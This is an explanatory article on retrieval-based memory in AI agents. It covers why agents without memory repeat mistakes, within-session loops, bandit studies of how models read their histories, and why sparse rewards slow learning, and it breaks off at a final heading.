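# Retrieval-based memory in AI agents: repeated mistakes and learning from rare rewards

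## What an AI agent keeps and loses between tasks

Retrieval-based memory lets an AI agent learn from its past work without retraining the model inside it. Here, an agent is an AI system that acts in steps in some environment, sees the results and chooses what to do next, such as a program that plays a video game or one that edits and tests software. A store outside the model keeps records of what happened, and in later tasks the agent retrieves the ones relevant to its current situation. Researchers have built such memories for two kinds of agent. Reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from numerical rewards, can look up how well an action turned out in similar situations. Agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots, can read transcripts of their earlier attempts, or notes on them. In both cases, the aim is to keep the agent from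 repeating mistakes and to help it learn more from rare successes.

### One agent, two days

Claude Code, from Anthropic, is a coding agent in which a language model, Claude, reads files, runs commands and edits code. In an invented but ordinary case, a developer asks it on Monday to fix a bug in a payments program. The agent runs the program's tests, and every one fails with the message "connection refused". Treating this as a fault in the code, it rewrites the networking module, runs the tests again and undoes the rewrite. After forty steps, it finds that the tests fail because they need Redis, a small database program, running on the same machine. It starts Redis, the tests run, and it fixes the original bug in ten minutes. The developer then closes the session.

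On Tuesday the developer opens a new session and asks for a second fix. Monday's repaired code is still there because it is saved on disk. The model is also the same as before, because its weights, the numbers set by training, did not change during Monday's forty steps, even when the agent found the cause.

The agent has lost the contents of its context window, the limited text that a language model can read at once. Anthropic explains that during a session the window holds the user's instructions, the files the agent has read, the agent's own responses and some material that never appears on the screen. It also held everything the agent had worked out about Redis. Each new session starts with a fresh window, according to Anthropic's documentation page *How Claude remembers your project*. So when the tests fail with "connection refused" on Tuesday, the agent suspects the code.

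An agent keeps what it learned in a session only if somebody saved it. Claude Code offers two ways to do that. The developer can write instructions in a file named CLAUDE.md, which the tool loads at the start of every session. The agent can also write notes for itself, which Anthropic calls auto memory. The tool loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes' index file, whichever limit comes first, and the agent opens separate files on single topics when it needs them. If the agent had put one line about Redis in the index on Monday, Tuesday's session would have started with the information that had taken forty steps to find.

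### Trajectories, returns and policies

A session is one continuous run of an agent; when it ends, the working text goes. The full record of one attempt at a task is a trajectory. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of memory in LLM agents, write it as a sequence of observations *o* and actions *a*:

τ = ⟨(o₁, a₁), (o₂, a₂), …, (o_T, a_T)⟩

Nobody can learn much from an attempt without knowing how it ended, so in what follows a trajectory also includes the outcome. In reinforcement learning the outcome takes the form of reward, a number that the environment returns after a step: 1 when the tests pass, for instance, and 0 otherwise. The return is the total reward from a given moment to the end of the attempt:

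G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T

Many methods discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor below 1 for each step of delay. Suppose that on Monday only the last step earned a reward, which was 1. Without discounting, the return from every earlier step is also 1, including the step in which the agent rewrote a networking module that had nothing wrong with it. Returns are therefore a poor guide to which steps led to the reward.

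A policy is a rule that maps situations to actions. For an LLM agent with a memory, Luo and colleagues write it like this:

a_t ~ π_θ(a_t | I, o_t, m_t), where m_t = Retrieve(M, o_t)

θ stands for the weights, I for the fixed instructions, o_t for what the agent observes at step t, M for the whole memory and m_t for the part of it that is retrieved. The sign ~ means that the model draws its action at random from the probabilities the policy assigns. (In practice, the earlier steps of the current session are also an input.) On Tuesday θ and I are the same as on Monday, and the error message makes o_t the same too. If m_t is empty, the agent draws from the same probabilities that produced Monday's mistake, so it may choose a better action, but only by chance. A retrieved memory changes the input m_t without changing the policy.

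### What counts as experience memory

Experience memory is a store outside the model's weights where an agent keeps what it learned from its own past sessions and can read it in later ones. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), which is about how Claude can learn from experience, uses nearly the same definition. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of that article, Anthropic's definition excludes three kinds of learning: changes to the weights, learning within a single conversation, and compaction, in which the model summarises old turns so that it can continue in a new context window. Each exclusion has borderline cases.

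Document search is the technique closest to experience memory. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of texts and puts the matching passages into the context window before the model answers. An experience memory can use the same software, even the same database, but it holds records of the agent's own attempts instead of other people's manuals and reports. The file CLAUDE.md is harder to classify. A person writes it, but Anthropic advises developers to add a line when "Claude makes the same mistake a second time", so a given line may well exist because of a particular failed session. Such a line does not count as experience memory here, because the developer noticed the mistake and generalised from it, and counting it would give the agent credit for the developer's work in a test of whether agents learn. The same sentence about Redis does count if the agent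 drew it from the failed run and saved it. A preference that the user dictates and the agent saves, such as "always use pnpm, not npm" (two tools for installing software packages), also counts, though only barely, because the agent picked it up in an interaction of its own.

In-context learning is when a model gets better at a task within one session by using examples or feedback in its context window, with no change to its weights. After finding the cause on Monday, the agent would probably have run the tests correctly for the rest of that session. Suppose the developer pastes Monday's entire transcript into a new window on Tuesday, which is possible because recent Claude models can take a million tokens (word fragments) at once. The transcript is experience memory because it comes from the agent's own past and someone kept it outside the model, although this crude form of retrieval fetches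 everything. When the model learns from the pasted text, that is in-context learning. A retrieved memory therefore helps only as far as the model can learn from the text in its window.

Compaction serves the session that is already running. When the context window is nearly full, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a structured summary, rereads up to five recently changed files and continues. A progress log looks much like this summary. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the documentation for a feature that gives Claude a folder of lasting files, recommends one for long software projects. The first session creates a log of what is done and what comes next, and every later session reads it before starting and updates it before ending. The log is experience memory because it carries over from one session to the next, even if an entry such as "login page finished, checkout page next" would be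 useless on any other project. A checkpoint saves the state of an interrupted run so that the run can resume. It is not experience memory, because saving the state does not by itself make the experience available to a new task, as AI Engineer points out in a chapter on agent memory.

Experience replay, a technique from reinforcement learning, stores an agent's past steps in a buffer, from which a training procedure repeatedly draws samples to adjust the agent's weights. In plain replay, the agent never consults the buffer when choosing an action, so the buffer is not experience memory, even though it holds the agent's own experience outside the weights. Some designs use stored experience for both training and lookup. *Position* (Pink, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agent that looks up stored episodes while it works and is periodically trained on the contents of the store. It is sensible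 to classify such a design by use, counting the lookups as experience memory but not the training.

### Episodic, semantic and procedural memory

Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from psychology. In 1972 Endel Tulving introduced the term episodic memory for the recollection of particular events, such as one's seventh birthday party, and distinguished it from semantic memory, the knowledge of facts and concepts. A person can know that Paris is the capital of France without remembering learning it. A third type, procedural memory, covers skills. People with damage to the medial temporal lobe, the region of the brain that includes the hippocampus, can still learn to play the piano without remembering the lessons.

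These terms also apply to the coding agent. Monday's transcript is episodic memory, the statement that the tests need Redis is semantic, and a script that starts Redis and then runs the tests is procedural. The terms are useful labels for what a store contains, but they mislead when people use them to make assumptions about how the memory behaves.

Episodic memory in Tulving's sense involves a feeling of going back to one's own past. An agent reads the transcript of its earlier task as text, just as it would read another agent's. The transcript is also verbatim, whereas people reconstruct an event each time they recall it, often with errors. An agent's summary of its transcript, however, can be as wrong as any recollection. "Semantic" suggests knowledge drawn from many experiences, but an agent can write down a general rule after a single event, and the rule will look as well supported as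 one based on fifty. "Procedural" is probably the most misleading of the three terms. A pianist doesn't look up how to move their fingers, but an agent with a written procedure has to find it, read it and then follow it. Anthropic warns that Claude treats even its standing instructions as context, with no guarantee of strict compliance.

### The case for episodic memory as the missing piece

In a February 2025 paper, Pink and colleagues take the psychological comparison further than most and argue that LLM agents lack the episodic memory they need to work over long periods. They imagine an agent that helps to develop Linux, a project with decades of history and more than 40 million lines of code. The agent would have to keep track of what happened, when, why and at whose request, while using the same amount of computation for each new token and without getting worse over time.

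Pink and colleagues list five properties that together mark out episodic memory. Three concern how the system operates:

- Long-term storage: the memory lasts across any amount of later text.
- Explicit reasoning: the agent can answer questions about what it remembers and reason from it.
- Single-shot learning: one exposure is enough, since some events happen only once.

The other two concern content. Memories are instance-specific, meaning that they keep the details of one particular occurrence, and contextual, meaning that they tie the event to when, where and why it took place. The authors then rate other kinds of memory on the same five counts, first in humans and animals and then in language models:

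| | Long-term | Explicit | Single-shot | Instance-specific | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic memory | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Semantic memory | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Procedural memory | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Working memory | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LLM: context window | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LLM: RAG | yes | yes | unclear | unclear | no |
| LLM: RAG over a graph of linked facts | yes | yes | unclear | unclear | unclear |
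| LLM: efficient fine-tuning (cheap further training) | yes | yes | no | no | no |

No existing method has all five, so Pink and colleagues propose combining the methods. The agent would move episodes out of its context window into an external store (encoding), bring relevant ones back (retrieval), and from time to time train the model's weights on their general content (consolidation). The design is based on complementary learning systems theory, which holds that the brain has a fast system that captures single events and a slow one that gradually extracts durable knowledge from them.

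They consider two objections to their view. The first is that context windows might grow until an agent can keep everything in view. They reply that this requires knowing in advance how far back the relevant information will lie, and that very long windows either cost too much or need compression that may lose details. The second is that external stores might be enough by themselves once developers attach enough context to each entry. They reply that such a store keeps growing and costing more, and will need some way of forgetting.

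That second reply seems weak, because an agent can merge or delete its notes without changing its weights. The "no" for RAG under context is also a weaker objection than it looks, since it reflects what developers usually save with a passage of text. They could also save the date, the task and the outcome, and Pink and colleagues suggest metadata of this kind. The paper is a position paper, with no experiment behind the ratings. It works well as a list of requirements, but it is less convincing as an argument that an agent needs consolidation into the weights, particularly as it leaves open how to do this without new training overwriting old knowledge (catastrophic interference).

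### From a past event to a better action

For Monday's forty steps to help on Tuesday, five things have to happen.

1. Record: something keeps the trajectory, including how it ended. If the log breaks off before the tests pass, the cause of the failure is missing from it.
2. Write: the agent, or another program, turns the record into an entry. This can be the raw transcript, a lesson (a short general statement such as "start Redis before running the tests") or a piece of code.
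3. Store: the entry goes somewhere that outlasts the session, in a form that a later search can find.
4. Retrieve: in a later session, something selects the entry and puts it into the context window.
5. Use: the agent acts differently because of it.

Pink and colleagues' "encoding" covers the first three steps. The fourth is the Retrieve function in Luo and colleagues' formula. The fifth happens inside the policy, where an entry can be in the context window and still not affect the action. Every step has to work, so even modest failure rates compound quickly. If each step worked four times out of five, independently of the others, the whole chain would work about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A disappointing result from an agent with memory is therefore not enough to identify which step failed.

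Retrieval needs some way to tell that an entry bears on the present situation even when the wording differs. The usual tool is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text or a state in such a way that similar items lie close together. A neural network produces the list. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no single one of them has a tidy meaning, but three numbers with labels are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the first stand for testing, the second for network connections and the third for databases:

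- Tuesday's error message: q = (3, 4, 0)
- The note about Redis: a = (2, 2, 1)
- A long note on testing the nightly database backups: b = (10, 0, 24)

One could compare two lists by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results, which gives their dot product. For the error message and the Redis note this is 3×2 + 4×2 + 0×1 = 14. For the error message and the backup note it is 3×10 + 4×0 + 0×24 = 30. By this measure the wrong note wins, merely because its numbers are large. Cosine similarity corrects for that by dividing the dot product by the lengths of the two lists, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squares:

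cos(q, a) = (q · a) / (|q| × |a|)

The lengths are 5 for the error message, 3 for the Redis note and 26 for the backup note, so the Redis note scores 14 / (5 × 3) ≈ 0.93 and the backup note 30 / (5 × 26) ≈ 0.23. Each list can be drawn as an arrow, and the cosine measures the angle between two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A retrieval system computes this score for the stored entries, or for a promising subset of them, and returns the few highest-scoring ones to the agent. The same calculation works when the list represents a video game screen instead of a sentence.

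A high score means only that two items resemble each other, so a note that wrongly blamed the networking module for "connection refused" could score as high as the correct one. Some agents don't use embeddings for memory. Claude Code keeps its memory in plain files instead, according to alexop.dev, a programmer's blog. It would find the Redis note by reading an index and opening the file that looks right.

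## Why an agent without memory repeats its mistakes

An agent that keeps nothing from a failure is as likely to fail the next time as it was the first time. If its weights are fixed, the new session contains nothing about the old one, and the agent meets the same situation again, the policy formula gives every action, including the wrong one, the same probability as before. If the coding agent had a 0.6 chance of blaming the networking module on Monday, it has a 0.6 chance on Tuesday.

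Making the mistake once does nothing to prevent the agent from making it again, though it won't necessarily do so. Over five such days, the agent would make the mistake three times on average, and it would be as likely to make it on the fifth day as on the first. Luo and colleagues attribute recurring reasoning errors in LLM agents to this statelessness, and *Beyond Outcome Feedback* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) likewise starts from the observation that useful information often disappears when an episode ends.

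### Where the argument can fail

An agent without memory can succeed on a second attempt because the model draws its actions at random, but its chance of success is the same as on the first. How much retrying helps depends on how failures are spread over tasks. Results from Zhang and colleagues, who ran an agent without stored experience three times on each task, give some idea of this spread. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 68.57% of attempts succeeded on the "seen" part of ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. If every task had carried the same risk, the agent would have failed about 3% of tasks all three times (0.3143³ ≈ 0.031). It failed 23.57% of them all three times, and those tasks account for three quarters of all failed attempts (0.2357 / 0.3143 ≈ 0.75). On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent failed 48% of tasks all three times, compared with the 19% expected if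 every task had carried the same risk.

An agent that fails a task three times may have made three different mistakes. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often wrong answers repeat by drawing 24 independent answers to each problem from two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Wrong answers were compared by final result in mathematics and by failing test output in programming. Depending on the model and the benchmark, between 40.5% and 78.0% of wrong answers matched an earlier wrong answer to the same problem. Some matches are inevitable in 24 draws, and two different broken programs can fail with the same output, so the top figure probably overstates how often mistakes repeat. Still, random sampling produces much less variety than one might expect.

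Without memory, even a stronger model has to rediscover facts that exist in only one place, such as an undocumented limit on a company's test server, every time it needs them, although it will find them faster. General skill can prevent many other mistakes, and it prevents more as models improve. For example, a good engineer who saw "connection refused" would check what was refusing the connection before rewriting anything, and a model that did the same would need no note about it.

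An agent without memory can avoid repeating a mistake if the environment supplies the answer or removes the problem. If the error message had read "start Redis first", Monday's forty steps would have been one or two. If Redis had still been running on Tuesday, there would have been no error. For a developer, writing a clear error message is often easier than building a memory system. But if Monday's agent had left behind a script that starts Redis before the tests, the environment would have been serving as the memory, because something the agent learned would have outlasted the session and changed what happened on Tuesday.

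Finally, later training may correct the fault, since the weights stay fixed only until the next update. Chen and colleagues' method, LEAF, deliberately uses training this way. It lets a model explore each problem with its last attempt in view, then trains the model to do without that attempt. On unseen problems, LEAF beat the strongest rival method by 1.59 and 1.83 percentage points on the two models tested. However, the provider decides when to update a commercial model, and the training data may never include a quirk of one private project.

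Between updates, an agent without memory therefore repeats only the mistakes that neither its training nor its surroundings let it avoid.

### Loops within a session

An agent without memory repeats mistakes across sessions because each session starts with an empty context window. But agents also repeat a failed action a minute later, while the failure is still in context, and agents with memory repeat mistakes they have notes about. These cases should be kept separate because a larger memory store doesn't help an agent that already has the failure in context.

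*DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop within a session as a repeated tool call with the same arguments and the same result, which adds no information. In one example, an agent built on Qwen3-8B had to count clusters of servers on a grid. It was supposed to search for an unvisited server, mark it as visited and search again. Instead, it searched three times without marking anything and got the same coordinates each time.

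Papers define loops differently, so their loop rates aren't comparable. *TIDE* (2026) counts every action that has no effect and every action on a path that returns the environment to an earlier state. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) is stricter and counts a step only from the third time an agent takes the same action in the same state. Even by that definition, repeats made up 48%, 88% and 77% of all steps in tasks that Jev-1.13.0 failed on three benchmarks. In a separate test, the model had chosen the right tool from a short list in all 200 cases, so it could evidently pick a sensible action without detecting that it had already tried that action twice. The percentages are high partly because a stuck agent keeps adding repeats until it runs out of steps.

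Stronger models escape loops more often. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), where agents navigate a large network of real-world knowledge, Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13% of easy tasks and recovered in 62% of those cases. On medium tasks, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B both had a loop rate of 73%, but Kimi K2 recovered more often (29% against 17%). On hard tasks, GPT-5 Nano visited its most-visited state 7.1 times on average. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.69 between action loops and success on the Lockbox puzzle. This is consistent with loops wasting an agent's limited steps, though a harder puzzle could also cause both the loops and the failures.

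However, agents do seem to learn from a mistake while it is still in context. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looks at pairs of errors within one task, where the agent had recovered from the earlier error. Agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors overall, but from 76.0% when the later error was of the same type as the earlier one. In 79.4% of the same-type pairs, the second recovery took no more steps than the first, compared with 63.5% overall. Part of the difference may be because some types of error are easy to recover from, so an agent that recovered once would do so again without having learned anything.

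How a program presents the history also matters. *MemArbiter* (2026) describes a system that chooses at each step which memories to show the model, and changes the selection after a failure. Under one of two limits on memory size, 4.33% of its steps repeated an earlier action in the same situation, compared with 24.85% and 38.64% for two other designs. Under the other limit, the figures were 12.99%, 26.99% and 38.49%.

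Showing a model its earlier mistake can make it more likely to repeat it. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B its own wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, told it that they were wrong and asked for corrections. It repeated the same wrong answer 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.6% in fresh attempts without the history. Seeing the mistake increased repetition in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was Olmo on MBPP+, a set of Python exercises where the feedback included the failed tests, and the difference there was small (36.4% with the mistake in view, 38.2% without). LEAF clears its memory every five attempts to stop a model from fixating on one approach in this way. Both models tested by Chen and colleagues are small, and Qwen3-8B ran with its thinking mode off, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

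### What bandit experiments show about reading a history

A multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines or "one-armed bandits", is a simple version of this difficulty. An agent chooses repeatedly among several options, each with an unknown chance of giving a reward, and sees only the reward from the option it chose. It has to explore, trying options to learn about them, and also exploit, choosing the one that looks best. The whole history fits easily into the context window, so forgetting can't explain a failure.

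In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave language models a choice of five buttons. One paid out 60% of the time and the others each paid out 40% of the time. In over 60% of runs, GPT-4 with a basic prompt and 500 rounds stopped pressing the best button early on and never returned to it. They tried different prompts with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and only one combination of model and prompt worked well. It was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a request to reason step by step, and a program's summary of how many times each button had been pressed and its average payoff. When they replaced the summary with the raw list of rounds and changed nothing else, the share of runs that never pressed the best button in the second half rose from 3% to 12%.

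A summary works well in a bandit problem because two numbers per button preserve everything that matters about the past, but it may not suit every task. Monday's debugging session has no such summary, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that writing the summary becomes a hard problem of its own in more complex settings.

A model can also draw the right conclusion from its history and then not act on it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, asked Gemma2 27B to use a standard method that scores each option by its average payoff plus a bonus for having been tried rarely. Its calculations identified the right option 87% of the time. In those cases, it chose that option only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best of the options it had already tried. They call this the knowing-doing gap.

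When one action filled its history, the smallest model tested, with 2 billion parameters, chose that action 96% of the time, regardless of the reward. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time. This tendency would help explain loops, because each repeat adds another copy of the action to the context and makes the next repeat more likely. Training on rewards reduced the tendency in the small model but did not eliminate it. The larger model came close to the standard method's performance once a program made it try every option at the start.

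Newer models read simple histories well. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) gave models finished histories of five options and asked which had the best average payoff. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got worse as the history grew longer, while GPT-5-mini was right every time. On harder problems, where the payoff also depended on a changing context, even GPT-5.2 did worse than linear regression, a basic statistical method.

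Models have improved less at choosing what to try than at judging the results. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, measured the two skills separately with a game of four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. A player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. People were right about 61% of the time, compared with 67.8% for a perfect player. Reasoning at length before each move reduced the accuracy models lost to bad final judgments by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced the accuracy they lost to badly chosen presses by only 3.0 points. Every model lost more accuracy through its choice of presses than people did. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen.

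Other results support this. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that enabling a model's thinking made its choices in a two-option bandit less random and, in some cases, made it seek out uncertain options more. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), models trained on bandit problems lost less reward overall than the untrained model but permanently abandoned the best option more often. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September 2026, on a task with noisy measurements. The model used 44.1% of its measurements on options it had already tested. On the paper's scale, it lost 0.93 through poor exploration and only 0.16 through picking the wrong option at the end. It ran at its lowest reasoning setting, and the prompt didn't mention measurement error, so these results don't show its best performance.

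The main difficulty for recent models in these tasks is therefore now gathering a useful record rather than reading it. Memory alone doesn't solve this. If Monday's agent had found a slow workaround and stopped there, it would have saved the workaround, and Tuesday's agent would have reused it without learning about Redis.

### Failures that nobody reports

An agent often doesn't know that it failed, unlike in the cases so far. Suppose a coding agent submits a change to the payments program, its own tests pass, and the session ends. A week later, the change causes a customer's refund to fail. This failure never appears in the agent's context window, so the agent has nothing to write a lesson about.

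Chen and colleagues tested a version of this case by showing the models their previous wrong answer and asking them to check and correct it, without revealing that it was wrong. The models repeated the wrong answer 62.8% of the time, averaged over both models and three benchmarks. With feedback, the figure fell to 35.9%. The kind of feedback mattered a good deal. In mathematics, the models learned only that the answer was wrong, and Qwen3-8B's repetition rate fell from 65.0% to 52.5%. On MBPP+, where the models also saw which tests had failed and how, Qwen3-8B's repetition rate fell from 79.2% to 36.5%, and the share of wrong answers it corrected on the next try rose from 16.7% to 54.6%.

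If an agent believes that a faulty change succeeded, memory may leave it worse off than having none, because the agent may save the method as one that works.

### Repetition despite a memory

Even an agent with a memory can repeat a mistake, because the writing, retrieval or use of a note may fail. A simple formula combines these risks:

P(mistake recurs) = p(1 − w r u)

Here p is the error rate without help, w is the chance that a correct note was written, r is the chance that the agent retrieves the note once it exists, and u is the chance that the agent follows it once retrieved. The product w r u is the chance that the note prevents the mistake. Otherwise the agent errs at its unaided rate, p. Without memory, w is zero, so the overall error rate is p, as in the argument from fixed weights.

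If p = 0.6, w = 0.9, r = 0.5 and u = 0.8, the whole chain works with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36, so the mistake recurs with probability 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.384. The memory therefore removes only about a third of the repeated mistakes. Improving retrieval, the weakest part, helps most. Perfect retrieval would lower the probability of recurrence to 0.168, compared with 0.36 for perfect note-writing and 0.33 for perfect use of retrieved notes.

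The formula assumes that following a note always prevents the mistake, and that the error rate is exactly p if any step in the chain fails. The second assumption is doubtful because an unusual situation may both confuse the agent and make the search fail, in which case mistakes will recur more often than the formula predicts. The formula also leaves out the harm that wrong notes can do. If the agent finds and follows a wrong note with probability b, and its error rate is then q, the chance of recurrence becomes p(1 − w r u − b) + bq. With b = 0.1 and q = 0.9, it rises from 0.384 to 0.414.

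Wrong notes can also come back after they are deleted. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a cycle they call error reproduction, in which an agent follows a faulty rule, the run is saved in its records, and the agent later derives the same rule from them.

No recent study measures all four quantities, but two give an idea of the outcome. In *DeepEdu-F* (2026), an educational agent added lessons to a playbook as it worked through 500 tasks, and it failed 142 of them. Of these failures, 115 (81.0%) had at least one similar failure later in the run, and 73 (51.4%) had at least five. Failures counted as similar if the descriptions of their errors had a cosine similarity above 0.8, which is a looser standard than "the same mistake". More importantly, the counts leave out mistakes that a lesson prevented, and there was no run without lessons for comparison.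 The study therefore shows that related failures continue while an agent is taking notes, but not how many failures the notes prevented.

*EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating u. In one group of tasks, an agent in a simulated home reads a history in which someone tries a drawer and finds it locked. The agent then gets a task that it could do using either that drawer or another one. The full history is in the context window as text, so writing and retrieval have in effect already succeeded. The error recurrence rate is the number of repeated mistakes in each episode divided by the number of decisions that depended on memory, capped at 1 and averaged over episodes. It was 14.1% for Gemini-3-Flash and 20.2% for GPT-5.4.

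Turning those rates into values of u requires a guess about p, because Liang and colleagues didn't test the models without the history. If an agent without the history would choose the locked drawer half the time, u is about 0.72 for Gemini-3-Flash and 0.60 for GPT-5.4. An agent can also avoid known mistakes and still fail. GPT-5.4-mini repeated fewer errors in these tasks (17.5%) than GPT-5.4, yet it completed only 19.0% of them, against 51.0% for GPT-5.4. Most of the smaller model's failures came from poor reasoning about a history it had in full.

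## Why rare rewards make learning slow

A reward is sparse when it arrives rarely, often only at the end of a long attempt. On Monday, for example, the coding agent worked for forty steps before it had any sign of success. Sparse rewards slow learning because the agent has to explore until it finds a success, and then work out which of its earlier actions caused it, a problem called credit assignment.

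The Atari games Skiing and Montezuma's Revenge show the difference. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) uses Skiing as its example of hard credit assignment. The player races downhill through gates, loses five seconds for each missed gate, and gets a single reward at the end that depends on the total time. Every run earns a reward, but the agent gets no signal linking a bad time to a gate missed near the top. In Montezuma's Revenge, getting any reward is hard. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the player has to climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down another ladder, jump to avoid an enemy, and climb a third ladder to reach the first reward, a key. DQN, an early neural-network agent that matched human players on many Atari games, scored 0 on this game after 200 million frames.

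### Ten steps with one reward at the end

Suppose an agent has to make ten choices in a row, each between two actions. The right action takes it to the next step, and the wrong one ends the attempt. The tenth right choice earns a reward of 1, and the others earn nothing. Knowing the right action at one step doesn't help at any other. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) introduced this problem, with any number of steps, as the Blind Cliffwalk.

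An agent that chooses at random gets all ten right with probability (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024, so on average it needs 1,024 attempts to see its first reward. What happens next depends on how it learns. A standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. In a simple version, the agent updates one estimate after each step:

Q(s, a) ← r + max Q(s′, a′)

r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Most versions move the old estimate only part of the way towards the new value. But the cliffwalk involves no chance, so replacing the estimate completely gives the exact value, as *Prioritized Sequence Experience Replay* (2019) notes in its analysis of the same problem. Every estimate starts at zero, and the agent takes the action with the higher estimate, choosing at random with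 equal probability if they tie.

In the first successful attempt, the agent updates steps one to nine from estimates that are still zero, so those steps learn nothing. Only the estimate for the tenth choice changes. The agent now knows what to do at step ten, but it is still tossing coins at steps one to nine. It learns the ninth choice the next time it reaches step ten, which takes nine lucky choices and therefore 512 attempts on average. The eighth choice then takes 256 attempts, and so on down to the first, which takes 2. The expected total is:

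1,024 + 512 + 256 + … + 2 = 2,046 attempts

The first success does little to help this agent, which fails 511 more times on average before it succeeds again. In *Continuous Episodic Control*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2022) describe the same weakness in agents that learn by slowly adjusting a neural network. These agents may fail in later episodes even after finding a solution.

An agent that stores the whole successful path also needs 1,024 attempts to find it, but then it can repeat the ten choices and succeed every time. This saves the 1,022 attempts that the other agent used to relearn a route it had already taken. With n steps, learning takes 2ⁿ attempts with the stored path and 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 without it, so storing the path always saves less than half of the attempts. At twenty steps, the agent would still need about a million attempts to find its first success.

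Repeating the whole path also leaves credit assignment unsolved. This is fine if the same actions always have the same effects and every step was necessary. But an agent that replayed all of Monday's steps would needlessly rewrite the networking module again before starting Redis.

### Why spreading credit at once is not enough

The figure of 2,046 applies to an agent that passes credit back one step at a time, and there are better methods. An agent can wait until the attempt ends and then credit all ten choices with the full return. Or it can keep the attempt in a replay buffer and update the steps in reverse order, so that each update uses an estimate that has just changed. With either method, it learns the whole path from its first success, after 1,024 attempts, as the agent with the stored path does.

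This objection is correct for an agent that keeps its estimates in a table, but the number of updates it needs depends heavily on their order. Suppose the buffer holds one attempt for each of the 1,024 possible sequences of choices, as in *Prioritized Sequence Experience Replay*. It contains 2,046 steps, only one of which earned a reward. Ten updates are enough if the agent works backward from that step. If it draws steps at random, it needs about 4,088 updates on average, because it has to draw the one rewarded step, then one of the two steps that lead to it, then one of the four before those, and so on. Schaul and colleagues measured gaps of several orders of magnitude between random order and a well-chosen one. These updates require computation but no further attempts.

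The objection is weaker for deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network holds the estimates. All the estimates depend on the same weights, so a large change that corrects one can spoil others. *Neural Episodic Control* (Pritzel, Uria and colleagues, 2017) gives this interference as one reason networks have to learn in small steps. It adds that when rewards are sparse, almost every training example has a reward of zero, so the network has few high rewards to learn from and predicts them badly.

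Small steps make learning slow even if credit reaches all ten choices at once. Suppose each success raises the agent's probability of choosing correctly at every step by one percentage point, from 50% to 51%, then to 52%, and so on. After the first success, its chance of another rises only from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 840 (0.51¹⁰ ≈ 0.00119). It needs 50 successes to become certain of every choice, which takes about 6,200 attempts. Replaying the stored path after the first success would avoid more than 5,000 of them. The one-point step is invented, and a real network could also learn from its failures, but the example shows why relearning can take far more attempts than the initial search.

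DQN adds another delay. To keep training stable, it calculates its targets with an older copy of the network, which it refreshes every 10,000 updates (Ramani, 2019, *A Short Survey on Memory Based Reinforcement Learning*). Credit can't move back another step until this copy is refreshed. In the ten-step problem, credit would need nine refreshes, or more than 80,000 updates, to get from the last choice to the first.

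Pritzel and colleagues compared several of these methods on 57 Atari games. Their own agent looks up stored returns from similar situations and can update a stored value quickly. Three of the other methods, Q*(λ), Retrace(λ) and A3C, use networks but pass rewards back over many steps at once. The table gives median scores across the games, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%.

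| Frames played | Q*(λ) | Retrace(λ) | A3C | Neural Episodic Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | −0.8% | −0.4% | 0.4% | 16.7% |
| 10 million | 13.0% | 17.3% | 3.6% | 54.6% |
| 40 million | 59.6% | 60.5% | 18.4% | 83.3% |

After a million frames, the three other agents had learned almost nothing, even though their updates spread credit widely. The speed of writing to memory could plausibly explain the gap, but the agents differ in other ways, and many of the 57 games give frequent rewards. By 40 million frames, or 185 hours of play, DQN with prioritised replay had reached 89.0% and overtaken the agent with memory.

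### Memory before the first reward

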